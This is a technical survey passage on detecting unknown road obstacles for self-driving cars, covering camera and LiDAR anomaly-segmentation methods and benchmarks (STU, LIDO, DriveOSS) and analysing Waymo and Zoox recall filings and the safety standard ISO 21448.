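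However, the road mask accounts for little of this. Passing RbA's scores to an unchanged SAM left AP on RoadAnomaly almost the same, at 85.9. Fine-tuning SAM's mask decoder on pasted objects raised it to 92.3, and adding the road-masked scores raised it only to 92.4. The mask added about two points on the Fishyscapes obstacles. With the largest SAM, the full method takes 367 milliseconds per image, twice as long as RbA. The team calls this overhead marginal.

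*SAFe* (2026) uses SAM 3, a newer version of SAM that also accepts text prompts. SAFe averages the anomaly scores within each mask, so a few noisy pixels can raise the score of a whole known region. To correct this, it prompts SAM 3 with known road classes and suppresses the scores wherever SAM 3 finds them. This improves earlier methods without retraining, but it makes them depend on the class list again. For example, if SAM 3 outlines a toy car when prompted with "car", the toy disappears from the anomaly map.

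### What counts as an obstacle

A class-agnostic detector finds things that look separate from their surroundings, but a car needs to detect the things it must not hit. The table lists cases where the two differ. The last column is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it assumes ordinary driving.

| On the road | Looks different from the road | Stands above the road | Worth braking or steering for |
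|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, lane marking | often | no | no |
| Manhole cover | yes | no | no |
| Flattened cardboard | yes | barely | no |
| Leaf pile | yes | yes | usually not |
| Drifting plastic bag | yes | yes | no |
| Crate, mattress | yes | yes | yes |
| Oil spill | yes | no | yes |

Appearance and height together remove the first three rows, but they can't separate a plastic bag from a crate of the same size, because none of these methods estimates weight or stiffness. A leaf pile is harder, because something solid may lie inside it. Braking hard for every bag would bring back the false alarms that Uber tried to suppress, but ignoring everything that looks like a bag would sometimes mean hitting a white stone.

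Raising recall makes this worse, because each additional box is less likely to find an unseen object. At OLN's recall on COCO, if a photograph contained ten unseen objects, its ten best boxes would find about two of them, its best 100 about three, and its best 1,000 between four and five. The last 900 boxes would add roughly one object. On a road, the extra boxes would fall on kerbs, patches of tar, parts of cars and objects on the pavement.

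### Road mask, depth and height

Restricting the search to the road removes most of these boxes. Varghese and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on finding the road well. Their anomaly score is 1 minus SAM 2's confidence that a pixel is road, so a parked car in the lane scores as high as a crate. On the Street Obstacle Sequences videos, AP was 7.1 when the prompt was a single point at the bottom of the image, 18.9 with three points on the road and two above it, and 93.3 with those points plus a box around the lower 70% of the image. On Lost and Found, the same prompts gave 4.5, 24.5 and 71.1.

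The team uses a depth check to remove flat patches such as manhole covers. A second model estimates depth from the single photograph, scaled from 0 to 1 in each frame. For every flagged patch, the method compares the median depth inside it with the median depth of the road pixels in a ring around it, and discards the patch if the two differ by less than 0.001.

The comparison works because an upright object hides the road behind it. If the camera is at height *h*, an object of height *H* at distance *d* hides the road as far as

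*d* × *h* / (*h* − *H*)

With the camera at 1.3 m, a crate 50 cm tall at 20 m hides the road behind it out to 32.5 m, so the road just above the crate in the image is over 12 m farther away than the crate. A manhole cover hides no road. A brick 10 cm tall at 40 m hides only 3.3 m of road, so the depth model has to be much more accurate to detect it.

On Lost and Found, the depth check raised mean F1 by only 0.7 points, far less than on the Street Obstacle Sequences. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for spills and flat debris such as cardboard. They argue that these are usually less dangerous than objects that stand up from the road, but oil is an exception. A car with LiDAR can measure distance directly instead of estimating height from a single photograph.

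Removing small patches is riskier. The 200-pixel minimum that helped on the Street Obstacle Sequences slightly lowered mean F1 on Lost and Found, where obstacles are small. In an image 2,048 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view, a brick 20 cm wide and 10 cm tall covers about 60 pixels at 40 m and reaches 200 only at about 22 m. The car in Tempe needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph under its braking limits, so at that speed the filter would delete the brick until the car was too close to stop.

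## STU and DriveOSS: unknown objects in LiDAR point clouds

Varghese and colleagues had to estimate from a single photograph whether a patch rose above the road. A LiDAR sensor measures this directly, by day or night, but the only information it records about appearance is how strongly each laser pulse came back. Unknown objects are detected far less accurately with LiDAR than with cameras. LIDO, a 2026 method, beat all its predecessors on STU, a LiDAR dataset of real road obstacles, with an AP of 15.0. Several camera methods exceed 90 on SegmentMeIfYouCan, though unknown objects fill a larger share of the scored data in those images.

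### How many points an object returns

STU and the newer DriveOSS use an Ouster OS1-128, whose 128 beams cover 45 degrees vertically, so neighbouring beams are about 0.35 degrees apart. The table assumes the same horizontal spacing, which is consistent with the roughly 100,000 points per scan in STU.

| Side facing the car | Points at 10 m | At 20 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate, 50 cm wide and 50 cm tall | 66 | 16 | 4 |
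| Brick, 20 cm wide and 10 cm tall | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |

The number of LiDAR points on an object falls with the square of its distance. A brick at 40 m covers about 60 pixels in a camera image, but most LiDAR scans would miss it. Combining scans helps, because at ten scans per second the crate at 40 m returns about 20 points in half a second. A car at 45 mph travels 10 m in that time, so the software has to align the scans. It also has to allow for the object's own movement. The published STU and DriveOSS results all come from single scans.

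Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, tried ignoring classes and looking for anything that rises from the road. They used Patchwork++, an algorithm that finds the ground and removes it. This worked at close range. Farther away, and on roads of varying shape, Patchwork++ often left patches of ground behind or removed objects along with the ground, and its settings were hard to adapt to different landscapes.

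### OSIS: clustering points that match nothing known

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, built OSIS, one of the earliest methods for this task. They worked at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, whose test car had killed Elaine Herzberg the year before. OSIS computes a feature vector for every point and then works in two steps:

1. It computes a prototype for each known object it detects and for each known background class such as road. A prototype consists of a typical feature vector μ and a variance σ². A point with feature vector φ of length *F* fits the prototype with a score of −‖φ − μ‖² / 2σ² − (*F*/2) ln σ². The point joins the best-fitting prototype, unless a learned constant *U* exceeds that score, in which case it counts as unknown.
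2. It groups the unknown points into objects with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that joins points lying close together. The distance between two points combines their distance in space with the distance between their feature vectors.

Suppose σ² is 1 and *U* is −3. A point at distance 1 from a car's prototype scores −0.5 and is assigned to the car. A point on a crate, at distance 4 from the nearest prototype, scores −8 and is labeled unknown. The output is more useful to a planner than a map of anomaly scores because software can track each unknown object separately.

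The known classes were vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. On TOR4D, a private dataset from North American cities, OSIS found 71% of the labelled unknown objects. On Rare4D, a separate set with 289 rare objects such as forklifts, tractors and horses, it found 67%. Annotators had labelled only objects that could be moved, so Wong and colleagues did not count false alarms, such as a kerb or a piece of wall reported as an object.

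Clustering points by position alone found 64% of the unknown objects in a test that first used the labels to remove all known points. Clustering by feature vectors found 76%, and combining the two found 80%.

*ElC-OIS* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also clusters the points that remain after removing known classes and background, but it uses a closed-set network to remove them. If that network labels a crate as road, the crate's points are discarded before clustering.

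### REAL and the objection about unlabelled objects

REAL (Jun Cen, Peng Yun and colleagues, 2022) labels points without grouping them into objects. It adds spare outputs to the classifier and trains them on synthetic unknowns made by resizing known objects, a LiDAR version of outlier exposure. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) tested a method of this design, OSeg, and found it clearly worse than an ordinary point-labelling network on both known and unknown classes. The comparison may be unfair because the unknown classes also included shapeless surfaces, which synthetic objects cannot imitate.

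Nekrasov and colleagues argue that open-set methods such as OSIS may not generalise to real roads because they rely on unknown objects being present in the unlabelled regions of the training data. In TOR4D, every point outside the four known classes is unlabelled, and OSIS treats these points as unknown during training. It therefore learns from many objects of the kind it later has to find.

The Rare4D result partly answers the objection, because OSIS did not train on those scenes and its recall of unknown objects was only 5 points lower there. But the TOR4D streets may also have contained unlabelled forklifts and tractors, and outsiders can't check because Uber never released either dataset. The objection does not cover REAL, which makes its own stand-ins for unknown objects and so raises the usual doubt about outlier exposure instead.

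### STU: objects checked against the training data

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded STU to remove this doubt. They looked through the miscellaneous objects in their training data, such as benches, bins and advertising posts, and chose test objects that were not among them. These include chairs, ladders, buckets, stuffed animals and a surfboard.

The dataset has 70 sequences with unknown objects, 19 for validation and 51 for testing, with the test labels withheld. The team staged 68 of them on quiet roads and found the objects in the other two during ordinary driving. Most objects are under a metre tall and return fewer than 50 points on average. The evaluation covers points within 50 m of the car, because SemanticKITTI, the main training dataset, has no labels beyond that distance. Unknown points make up 0.03% of all points, or a few dozen per scan.

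The table shows results on the withheld test set. All the methods except LIDO use Mask4Former3D, a network that proposes regions in a point cloud much as Mask2Former does in an image.

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Max logit | 1.0 | 81.5 |
| Extra class trained on unlabelled points | 3.9 | 78.6 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.2 | 58.1 |
| LIDO | 15.0 | 34.3 |

The scores transfer poorly from images to point clouds. RbA, which flags whatever fits no known class, has an AP above 90 on both SegmentMeIfYouCan sets but below 1 here. Some of the drop may be because RbA's developers shortened the transformer decoder, while Nekrasov and colleagues did not. Their main explanation is that the network misclassifies unknown objects with high confidence, such as a chair on the road that it labels "other vehicle" in one scan. The ensemble does better because its three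 separately trained networks sometimes disagree about such an object.

A control test suggests that the sensor is part of the difficulty. The team ran four camera methods on the front camera and scored them on the LiDAR points in its view. On the validation scenes, RbA had an AP of 37.1, against 6.9 for the LiDAR ensemble over all directions. But the camera methods had more false alarms, with FPR95 between 62% and 78%, against 37% for the ensemble. The team attributes this partly to car parks and the backs of traffic signs, which have no label in Cityscapes but count as known in STU, and partly to points that land on the wrong pixel at the edges of the image.

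### LIDO: unusual directions and short vectors

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) presents LIDO, a method for detecting unknown objects from the network's features without training on any such objects. For each point, LIDO computes two feature vectors and derives a score from each.

The first vector serves to label the point. During training, LIDO averages the vectors of correctly labelled points in each class, giving more weight to confident ones, to obtain a prototype. A test point takes the class whose prototype has the most similar direction. Its anomaly score is

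(1 − largest cosine similarity) × (entropy / ln *C*)

where *C* is the number of known classes. Dividing by ln *C* puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high only if the point resembles no prototype and the network is also unsure about its class.

LIDO computes an anomaly score from the length of the second vector, *f*. In training, each known point adds max(0, 5 − ‖*f*‖²) to the loss, so the network learns to give known points a squared length of at least 5. The anomaly score is max(0, 1 − ‖*f*‖²/5). LIDO averages the two scores.

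Suppose a point on a crate has a largest similarity of 0.6, a scaled entropy of 0.5 and a squared length of 2. Its scores are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, so the average is 0.4. A road point with a similarity of 0.98, an entropy of 0.05 and a squared length of 8 scores practically 0. (LIDO also rescales the first score so that its maximum is 1, which the example leaves out.)

The length score assumes that unknown objects get short vectors, but the network isn't trained to do this because it never sees any. It learns only to give known classes long vectors, so an unfamiliar shape might get a long one too. This seems to happen on the STU validation scenes, where the length score alone had an AP of 16.7 but an FPR95 of 100%, so it ranked some unknown points well and missed others completely. The first score alone had an AP of 14.8 and an FPR95 of 36.6%, and the average of the two scores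 had 27.5 and 34.9%.

On the withheld test set, AP was only 15.0, though this was nearly three times the ensemble's. AP on the validation scenes shows that the gain comes almost entirely from nearby objects.

| Distance | Ensemble | LIDO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 7.6 | 40.8 |
| 10 to 20 m | 8.5 | 44.1 |
| 20 to 30 m | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 30 to 40 m | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 50 m | 0.03 | 0.02 |

LIDO is useful mainly within 20 m. The Tempe car needed at least 29 m to stop from 45 mph, so at that speed LIDO would usually detect an obstacle too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

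### Inserting objects into real scans

Mosco and colleagues also made test sets for older and coarser sensors by inserting computer models of 29 kinds of object, such as sofas, bathtubs and tents, into real scans. The sets cover 10,590 scans from LiDARs with 32, 40 and 64 beams. They inserted each object as follows:

1. They resized the model and placed it on a flat surface, such as the road.
2. They projected the scan and the object onto a grid with one row per laser beam and kept only the nearest point in each cell. This hides whatever is behind the object and gives the object the same pattern of lines as the rest of the scan.
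3. They computed how strongly each point would reflect the pulse, from the material, the angle of the surface and the distance, and added some noise.

With one object per scan, on the road, LIDO has an AP of 10.6 on the 64-beam set, against 6.2 for the ensemble, but on the 32-beam set it has 6.8, against 18.3 for the ensemble. Its anomaly training also lowers accuracy on the known classes of the 32-beam set, where its mIoU is 60.6, compared with 72.8 for the same kind of network trained normally. On the 40- and 64-beam sets, the loss is only 1 to 4 points. Mosco and colleagues suggest that the sparse 32-beam scans give the network too few points to build good prototypes.

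Yan and colleagues doubt that inserted objects can fully reproduce the reflections, noise and gaps of real ones, a concern also raised about objects pasted into images. The concern matters less here than in outlier exposure, because the inserted objects appear only in the tests, so networks cannot learn to recognise the insertion.

### DriveOSS: five kinds of weather and a rule about position

DriveOSS, released in October 2026, has 12,661 frames from 52 sequences. Each frame combines one LiDAR scan with six camera images and a satellite-navigation position. The 19 sequences without unknown objects are for training and checking known-class segmentation, and the other 33 are for tuning and testing rejection. Yan and colleagues recorded the two groups on separate routes, so a network can't benefit from memorizing a street. They trained on 2,240 DriveOSS frames plus SemanticKITTI and a set of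 rainy Australian drives.

Some of the unknown objects were staged, and others turned up during ordinary driving. They include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, shopping carts and fallen signs. The position rule for outliers covers parking areas and the kerb as well as the road. Fixtures beyond these areas are labelled "other object", which the evaluation ignores, so a method can flag a bench without penalty.

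The rule sorts objects by danger instead of novelty, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that STU was built to provide. The outliers include small bins and advertising signs, and SemanticKITTI's "other object" class also contains such objects, so the networks may have seen them unlabelled in training. Nekrasov and colleagues excluded such objects from STU's scores because they observed that methods react strongly to them.

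The table gives the weather in the test set. The last column is the number of unknown points divided by the number of frames.

| Condition | Test frames | Unknown points per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,766 | 502 |
| Night | 357 | 120 |
| Cloudy | 666 | 107 |
| Rain | 618 | 108 |
| Snow | 352 | 255 |
| All | 3,759 | 308 |

About three-quarters of the unknown points come from clear scenes. Because the scores pool all points, they reflect performance in rain and at night less than the number of frames suggests, and the paper doesn't report separate results for each condition.

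### Reading the DriveOSS results

Yan and colleagues tested three LiDAR networks with five anomaly scores each. They also tested LIDO, and tested two of the three networks again with camera images added. The table shows a selection of the results. Outlier IoU measures the overlap between the points a method labels "outlier" in its final output and the true outlier points. Mean IoU is the average over the 19 known classes on the same test scenes.

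| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Outlier IoU | Mean IoU, rejection off | Mean open-IoU, rejection on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.7 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 1.07 | 41.0 | 23.0 |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.8 | 45.9 | 3.5 | 0.51 | 29.6 | 8.4 |
| LCPS, entropy | 79.8 | 47.0 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 33.8 | 20.8 |
| LCPS with camera, entropy | 78.7 | 54.4 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 34.0 | 17.4 |
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.9 | 100.0 | 12.6 | 0.32 | 31.1 | 9.6 |
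| Mask4Former3D with camera, RbA | 45.4 | 100.0 | 5.8 | 0.21 | 28.5 | 11.3 |

LIDO has an AUROC of 91.7%, the chance that an unknown point outscores a known one, but its AP is only 4.4% because known points far outnumber unknown ones. If a frame has about 100,000 scored points, as many as a whole STU scan, about 8,300 known points outrank an unknown one on average, and there are only 308 unknown points in all.

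At the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown points, LIDO finds 293 of the 308 and wrongly flags 32.7% of the known ones, or about 33,000. Fewer than 1% of the flagged points are therefore unknown, and the outlier IoU is 293 / (308 + 33,000), or 0.9%. The measured outlier IoU of 1.07%, the best in the comparison, is slightly higher, probably because its threshold was set on the validation drives.

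Mask4Former3D with RbA has nearly three times LIDO's AP but an FPR95 of 100%. Both are possible because AP depends mostly on the top of the ranking, while FPR95 depends on the unknown points near the bottom. A method that ranked 40 of the 308 unknown points above everything else and scattered the other 268 at random would have an AP of about 13%, but it would have to flag about 94% of the known points to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Mask4Former3D seems to behave similarly, clearly recognising a few objects as unknown and confidently assigning known classes to others. Its outlier IoU of 0.32% is about what a method would get by flagging every point, since 308 is 0.31% of 100,000.

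At a strict threshold, this method would find a few objects with fewer false alarms than LIDO, so developers might prefer it in a car. Neither method is close to usable as the only safeguard. A method that misses most obstacles can still supplement other sensors, as long as it doesn't mark a third of every scene as unknown.

LIDO's AP is also much lower on DriveOSS than on STU (4.4 against 15.0), even though unknown points are a larger share of the scored points there and FPR95 is about the same. Some known points must therefore score very high as unknowns. The class scores below suggest that traffic signs are one likely source.

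### What rejection does to the known classes

Yan and colleagues apply open-IoU, the metric from *DenseHybrid*'s image tests, to LiDAR points. Suppose a scene has 1,000 car points. The network labels 900 correctly and also labels 50 building points "car", so the ordinary IoU is 900 / 1,050, or 86%. Now the method rejects 300 of the 900 but leaves a chair with 40 points labeled "car". The open-IoU, which counts both errors, is 600 / 1,090, or 55%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the rejected car points.

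Turning on rejection lowers LIDO's mean score from 41.0 to 23.0. The score for buildings hardly changes, from 96.8 to 94.0, but cars drop from 68.2 to 38.8. Traffic signs drop from 70.3 to 0.2 because LIDO rejects almost every sign it had labelled correctly. A planner using this output would gain unknown objects but lose many cars that were labelled correctly without rejection.

Rejection accounts for only part of the loss, because the networks had already become worse at known classes. LIDO's ordinary mean IoU was 58.4 on the drives without unknown objects and 41.0 on the test drives, which took place on other roads. All six networks lost accuracy on the test drives, by 4 to 20 points. Known objects look less familiar on an unfamiliar street, so a rejection method can easily mistake them for unknown ones.

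### Adding cameras

Yan and colleagues compared two networks with and without camera images and got inconsistent results, even though adding images should help because cameras supply the texture that LiDAR lacks.

Adding images raised LCPS's known-class mIoU by 2.1 points on the drives without unknown objects, but by only 0.3 on the test drives. Images raised its AUROC for max logit from 46.1 to 74.6 but did not help softmax or entropy. For Mask4Former3D, images raised known-class mIoU by 13.5 points on the drives without unknown objects and lowered it by 2.7 on the test drives. They also made its anomaly ranking worse with all five scores, by up to 23.5 points of AUROC. The team concludes that features which help a network recognise known classes do not necessarily separate unknown objects from those classes.

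This is weak evidence against cameras themselves. Both combined networks received only the front image, while the LiDAR scan covers all directions, so they had no image of objects beside or behind the car. The image branch in Mask4Former3D was also a small standard network, ResNet-18, without the general-purpose features that helped PixOOD. In Nekrasov and colleagues' control test, by contrast, camera methods ranked unknown objects much better than LiDAR methods on the same kind of scene. It seems more likely that these two ways of combining the sensors use the images poorly than that the images contain nothing useful.

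### Running times

Yan and colleagues measured the time per frame on a desktop RTX 4090 card.

| Network | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|
| P3Former | 51 |
| LIDO | 68 |
| LCPS | 86 |
| Mask4Former3D | 104 |
| Mask4Former3D with camera | 106 |
| LCPS with camera | 180 |

Computing the anomaly scores adds at most 0.25 milliseconds, so nearly all the time goes to the segmentation network. At ten scans per second, a network has 100 milliseconds for each scan. P3Former, LIDO and LCPS without images fit within that limit on this card. A car at 45 mph travels 1.4 m while LIDO processes a scan. The ensemble that beat LIDO on the 32-beam scans is much slower. On a data-centre card, Mosco and colleagues measured 876 milliseconds per STU scan with its three networks running in parallel, compared with 90 for LIDO. The car would travel about 18 m in that time, almost the whole distance at which either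 method works well.

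## Waymo's recalls and what is known of deployed systems

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several US cities. Much of what the public knows about how they handle unusual obstacles comes from recall reports, which manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. In May 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, in which nobody was hurt (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

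Waymo said the collisions may have resulted from how its system detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection, but did not say how many of the 16 each explains. Both explanations seem to imply that the car registered something. The collisions may therefore have more in common with the crash in Tempe, where Uber's car detected an object but did not treat it as an obstacle, than with cases where a network labels a crate as road.

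A chain is hard to detect. In an image 2,048 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view, a chain 1 cm thick is only about one pixel thick at 20 m. Neighbouring beams of the LiDAR used for STU are 12 cm apart at that distance, so a chain that hangs level can lie between two of them. Waymo's own sensors may have finer resolution. Unlike a fallen crate, a chain can also be a traffic control device. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA counted gates and chains as such devices, like signs and signals, where they control traffic on private property.

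NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing with no other moving vehicle involved or apparently breaking traffic laws. The agency identified seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later disclosed nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Waymo wrote that it had already noticed the problem and was changing the software when the investigation began. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall, so the recall did not change the cars' software. The last collision happened during the update, and Waymo did not state which version that car was running.

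### Detection, judgement and response

A car can fail to detect a hazard, detect it but underestimate the danger, or judge the danger correctly and still respond badly. The table sorts the recalls of Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, by what failed.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the car met | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | utility pole in an alley | judgement: the pole had a low "damage score" |
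| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | chains, gates, similar barriers | detection or response |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | flooded lane on a fast road | response: the car slowed but did not stop |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | closed freeway ramps and lanes | detection, priorities or both |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | heavy smoke at a fire | detection and response |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | closed freeway lanes | unclear |
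| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | police officer directing traffic | response: the car moved off when it lost sight of the officer |

Waymo's account of the pole is the most specific. On 21 May 2024 an empty car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
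2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. No other object nearby would have made the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the damage score. It is presumably an estimate of the harm that hitting an object would do, which a car needs to drive over flattened cardboard without braking. If so, the software detected the pole and judged it fairly harmless to hit. An anomaly score would probably not have helped, because "pole" is one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The car also had time to stop. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a third-party copy of the crash report, gives the car's speed as 8 mph. A car can stop from that speed in about 1 m at Uber's old braking limit.

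Waymo changed both the software and the map within about two weeks. According to Safe Autonomy's blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), the filing describes no mapping error. But Waymo wrote that the map updates would ensure the map met its specifications near poles, which suggests that the map had not met them in this alley.

In the flooding case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo does not explain whether the software underestimated the hazard or lacked a rule for stopping on a fast road. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and had to file an amended report.

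The construction-zone recall involves objects that a car may already recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and one day in May when seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Cones are familiar objects and the gap between them is free road, so a network could label every pixel correctly and still miss a closure marked only by how the cones are arranged. Anomaly benchmarks do not test for this. Waymo attributed the events to a failure to recognise the construction zone, too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

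Waymo finished updating its cars on 29 June, but the problem returned. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Three cars had entered a closure on US 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and was still working on a fix for closed lanes.

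The vehicle count for the November recalls comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the filings. It also describes the collision behind the second recall, in which a car stopped for an officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind cross-traffic, then moved off and hit another vehicle. If the summary is accurate, the car dropped an instruction once it could no longer see the person who gave it, much as Uber's software dropped an object's history when its label changed.

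Zoox's recall followed a single event on 20 June 2026, when an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote operator guided it back out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox wrote that its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Smoke is dangerous mainly because it hides other things, so marking it as an unknown object would be useful only if the planner then treated the space behind it as possibly occupied. A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA had spoken of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

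### What the filings leave out

The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "not reported" in 2024 and 2025, and the companies left the field empty on the 2026 forms for flooding, construction zones and smoke. None of these filings gives the label the software assigned to the object or how long before the collision the software detected it. The NTSB published both for the Tempe collision, with times to a tenth of a second.

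The filings also contain no mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 16 collisions. Waymo wrote that its update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting barriers but gave no figure from before or after.

NHTSA had asked Waymo for most of this information in a June 2024 letter. It requested the miles driven and incidents per month in each area, and the causes and contributing factors of each incident. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies gated areas, and how the system handles a barrier or sign that someone has moved since the company mapped the area. The agency wrote that some of the crashes involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. The recall report does not include Waymo's answers.

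NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and barrier recalls among its reasons (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then it had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

Similar collisions continued after the remedy. In a July 2025 report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward into it at 2 mph. In a November 2025 report, also reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a car in Atlanta slowed and steered left for a fallen utility line hanging in its lane, then touched it at 12 mph. Both cars reacted to the object before hitting it, which shows that detecting a barrier is not enough to avoid it. The Atlanta car may have misjudged where the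 line hung, since thin objects are hard to locate. Two incidents are too few to show whether such collisions have become rarer.

### Obstacles without a class

Developers also publish some of their methods for handling obstacles that their systems cannot classify. One method is to cluster LiDAR points, as Uber's researchers did in OSIS, and track each cluster without assigning it a class.

Another method is an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something. The textbook version keeps a running score ℓ for each cell and updates it with every laser pulse:

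ℓ_new = ℓ_old + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability, judging by that pulse alone, that the cell is occupied. The score starts at 0, which means 50%. Suppose *p* is 0.7 when a pulse bounces back from the cell and 0.4 when it passes through. If a crate reflects all three pulses that reach its cell, the probability rises to 93%. If a chain reflects one pulse while four pass above and below it, the probability falls to 32%, so a planner that treats cells under 50% as free would drive into the chain even though the car had detected it. The recall report does not link Waymo's collisions to a grid like this.

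An occupancy grid needs no class list, so it registers a mattress the same way it registers a car. But it does not show whether an object is hard or soft, or whether it is about to move. In 2022 Tesla presented a camera-based version, an occupancy network that estimates which small blocks of space are filled and how they are moving, whether or not the system recognises the object. Tesla gave demonstrations but no scores on the public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot compare the network with the methods tested there.

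Free-space networks mark how far the drivable surface extends in each direction, rather than detecting objects. Nvidia, which sells computers for cars, has described one called OpenRoadNet. Such a network learns from labelled images, so an unfamiliar object could still cause it to extend the free space too far.

End-to-end driving models go from sensor data to a planned path in one network and may keep no list of objects. Waymo's EMMA, a research model from 2024, can also list objects when prompted, but a model without such an output has no label to reject. If it drove into a crate, investigators could not tell from its output whether it had missed the crate or treated it as harmless. They would have to replay the scene with changes, such as a larger crate, and compare the paths.

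No public document seems to show a method from the anomaly, open-world or LiDAR benchmarks running in a production car. Employees of Toyota, Aptiv and Continental have written some of the papers, but they tested their methods on recorded images. The lack of public documents is weak evidence about what carmakers use, since they have little reason to publish it. For example, Waymo's damage score became public only after a car hit a pole. However, the false alarms and processing times of the pixel methods suggest that few could be used in a car unchanged.

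### Searching recorded drives

A rejection method can be useful without controlling the brakes. Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, used one to search old recordings, in a project partly based at the car-parts supplier Continental. In their example, a self-driving car hits a dog, and investigators want to find every earlier encounter with a dog. A company may hold millions of hours of video, far too much to process again for each question. The method therefore builds an index once:

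1. RbA, fine-tuned on pasted objects, marks unknown objects in each frame. A meta-classifier like that of Chan and colleagues discards likely false alarms. A road mask, with its gaps filled in, then removes everything off the road.
2. A simple tracker links segments in successive frames if they overlap enough and their centres are close. It deletes any track shorter than ten frames.
3. CLIP turns the cropped image of the object in each frame into a vector. When a user types "dog", the program compares the word's vector with every crop, and the best match in a track becomes the score of the whole track.

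A track takes the highest score among its crops, so if three crops of one dog match the word at 0.20, 0.22 and 0.31, the track scores 0.31. One clear view of the animal is enough to find it, but one misleading crop can also put the wrong track in the results. Shoeb and colleagues report that tracking, the road mask and the false-alarm classifier each improved retrieval.

This task is easier in an archive than while driving. At ten frames per second, the ten-frame rule adds a one-second delay, during which a car at 45 mph travels 20 m. In an archive the delay does no harm, and a person can dismiss a false alarm by glancing at a few images.

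Missed objects are a more serious weakness because they never enter the index. RbA misclassifies some distant animals as pedestrians, so a search for dogs could miss them. An empty result therefore does not prove that the fleet's cars have never encountered a dog.

Shoeb and colleagues also suggest using the method to work within a car's limits on storage and data transmission. The car would keep or upload only the sequences with unusual objects. The rejection method would then run on board, but its mistakes could waste data, not cause a crash.

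### What the rules ask

The standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. A typical example is a camera network that labels a mattress as road. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers following it reduce the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Searching recorded drives helps by turning unnoticed scenes into known ones that engineers can test.

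ISO 21448 sets no minimum recall for unknown objects, so the developer has to argue that the system detects enough of them. A rejection method could support this argument as a backup. If an occupancy grid and an anomaly score each miss one obstacle in 20, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 400. If both tend to miss thin objects, the combined miss rate could be close to one in 20. The argument therefore depends on testing the two on the same objects, but the benchmarks do not do this because they were built to compare single methods.

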